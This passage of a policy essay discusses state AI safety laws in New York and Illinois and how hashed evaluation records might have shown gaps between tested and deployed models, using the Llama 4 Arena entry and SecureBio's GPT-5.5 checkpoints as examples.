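New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on modified versions, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act also requires developers to explain when a modification is large enough to require disclosure. The state office that administers the act can adopt implementing rules, so it might be able to define a substantial modification more precisely without a new law.

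Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and identify material deviations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

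An auditor of internal controls could reasonably ask how the developer ensures that it deploys the model it tested. But the auditor could approve the paperwork without comparing any files, and a provider may change its service many times between annual audits.

### Applying the record to Llama 4 and GPT-5.5

If Arena had required an evaluation record for Llama 4, the weights field would have contained the hash of the experimental Maverick's weights. Meta published the released Maverick's weights, so anyone could have hashed them and seen that the two didn't match. They would have needed Meta's original files, because converting the weights to another format also changes the hash. A mismatch would not have shown how much the difference mattered, which Arena learned only by testing the released version.

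Meta could have defeated this check by falsely recording the released model's hash while the experimental version answered Arena's visitors. To catch this, Arena would have had to run the published weights itself and compare the answers, or require attestation. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, so there is no particular reason to think it would have lied. The check would mainly have let Arena's software detect the difference automatically, instead of relying on readers to notice one phrase in an announcement.

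For GPT-5.5, SecureBio would have needed a record for each of the two checkpoints it tested in April 2026. The safeguards field would have shown that the biological filters were off, and the test field would have given the dates. OpenAI disclosed both, so the records would have added only the hashes, which identify the exact checkpoints.

Outsiders could not have compared those hashes with the deployed model, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.5's weights. An auditor with access to OpenAI's servers could have made the comparison, and customers could have used attestation if OpenAI had offered it. Either check would have revealed a mismatch, but a mismatch gives no more information about the size of the difference than OpenAI's statement that the checkpoints "differ slightly".

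The permitted-changes field would have been more useful here. OpenAI and SecureBio could have agreed in advance that the virology score would carry over if a short repeat test on the final weights came within two percentage points of the original. OpenAI could then have run that test before publishing the system card. Without that agreement, the record would have limited SecureBio's results to the two checkpoints until SecureBio repeated its tests on the deployed model. The refusal tests would have needed repeating in any case, because customers use GPT-5.5 with the filters on.
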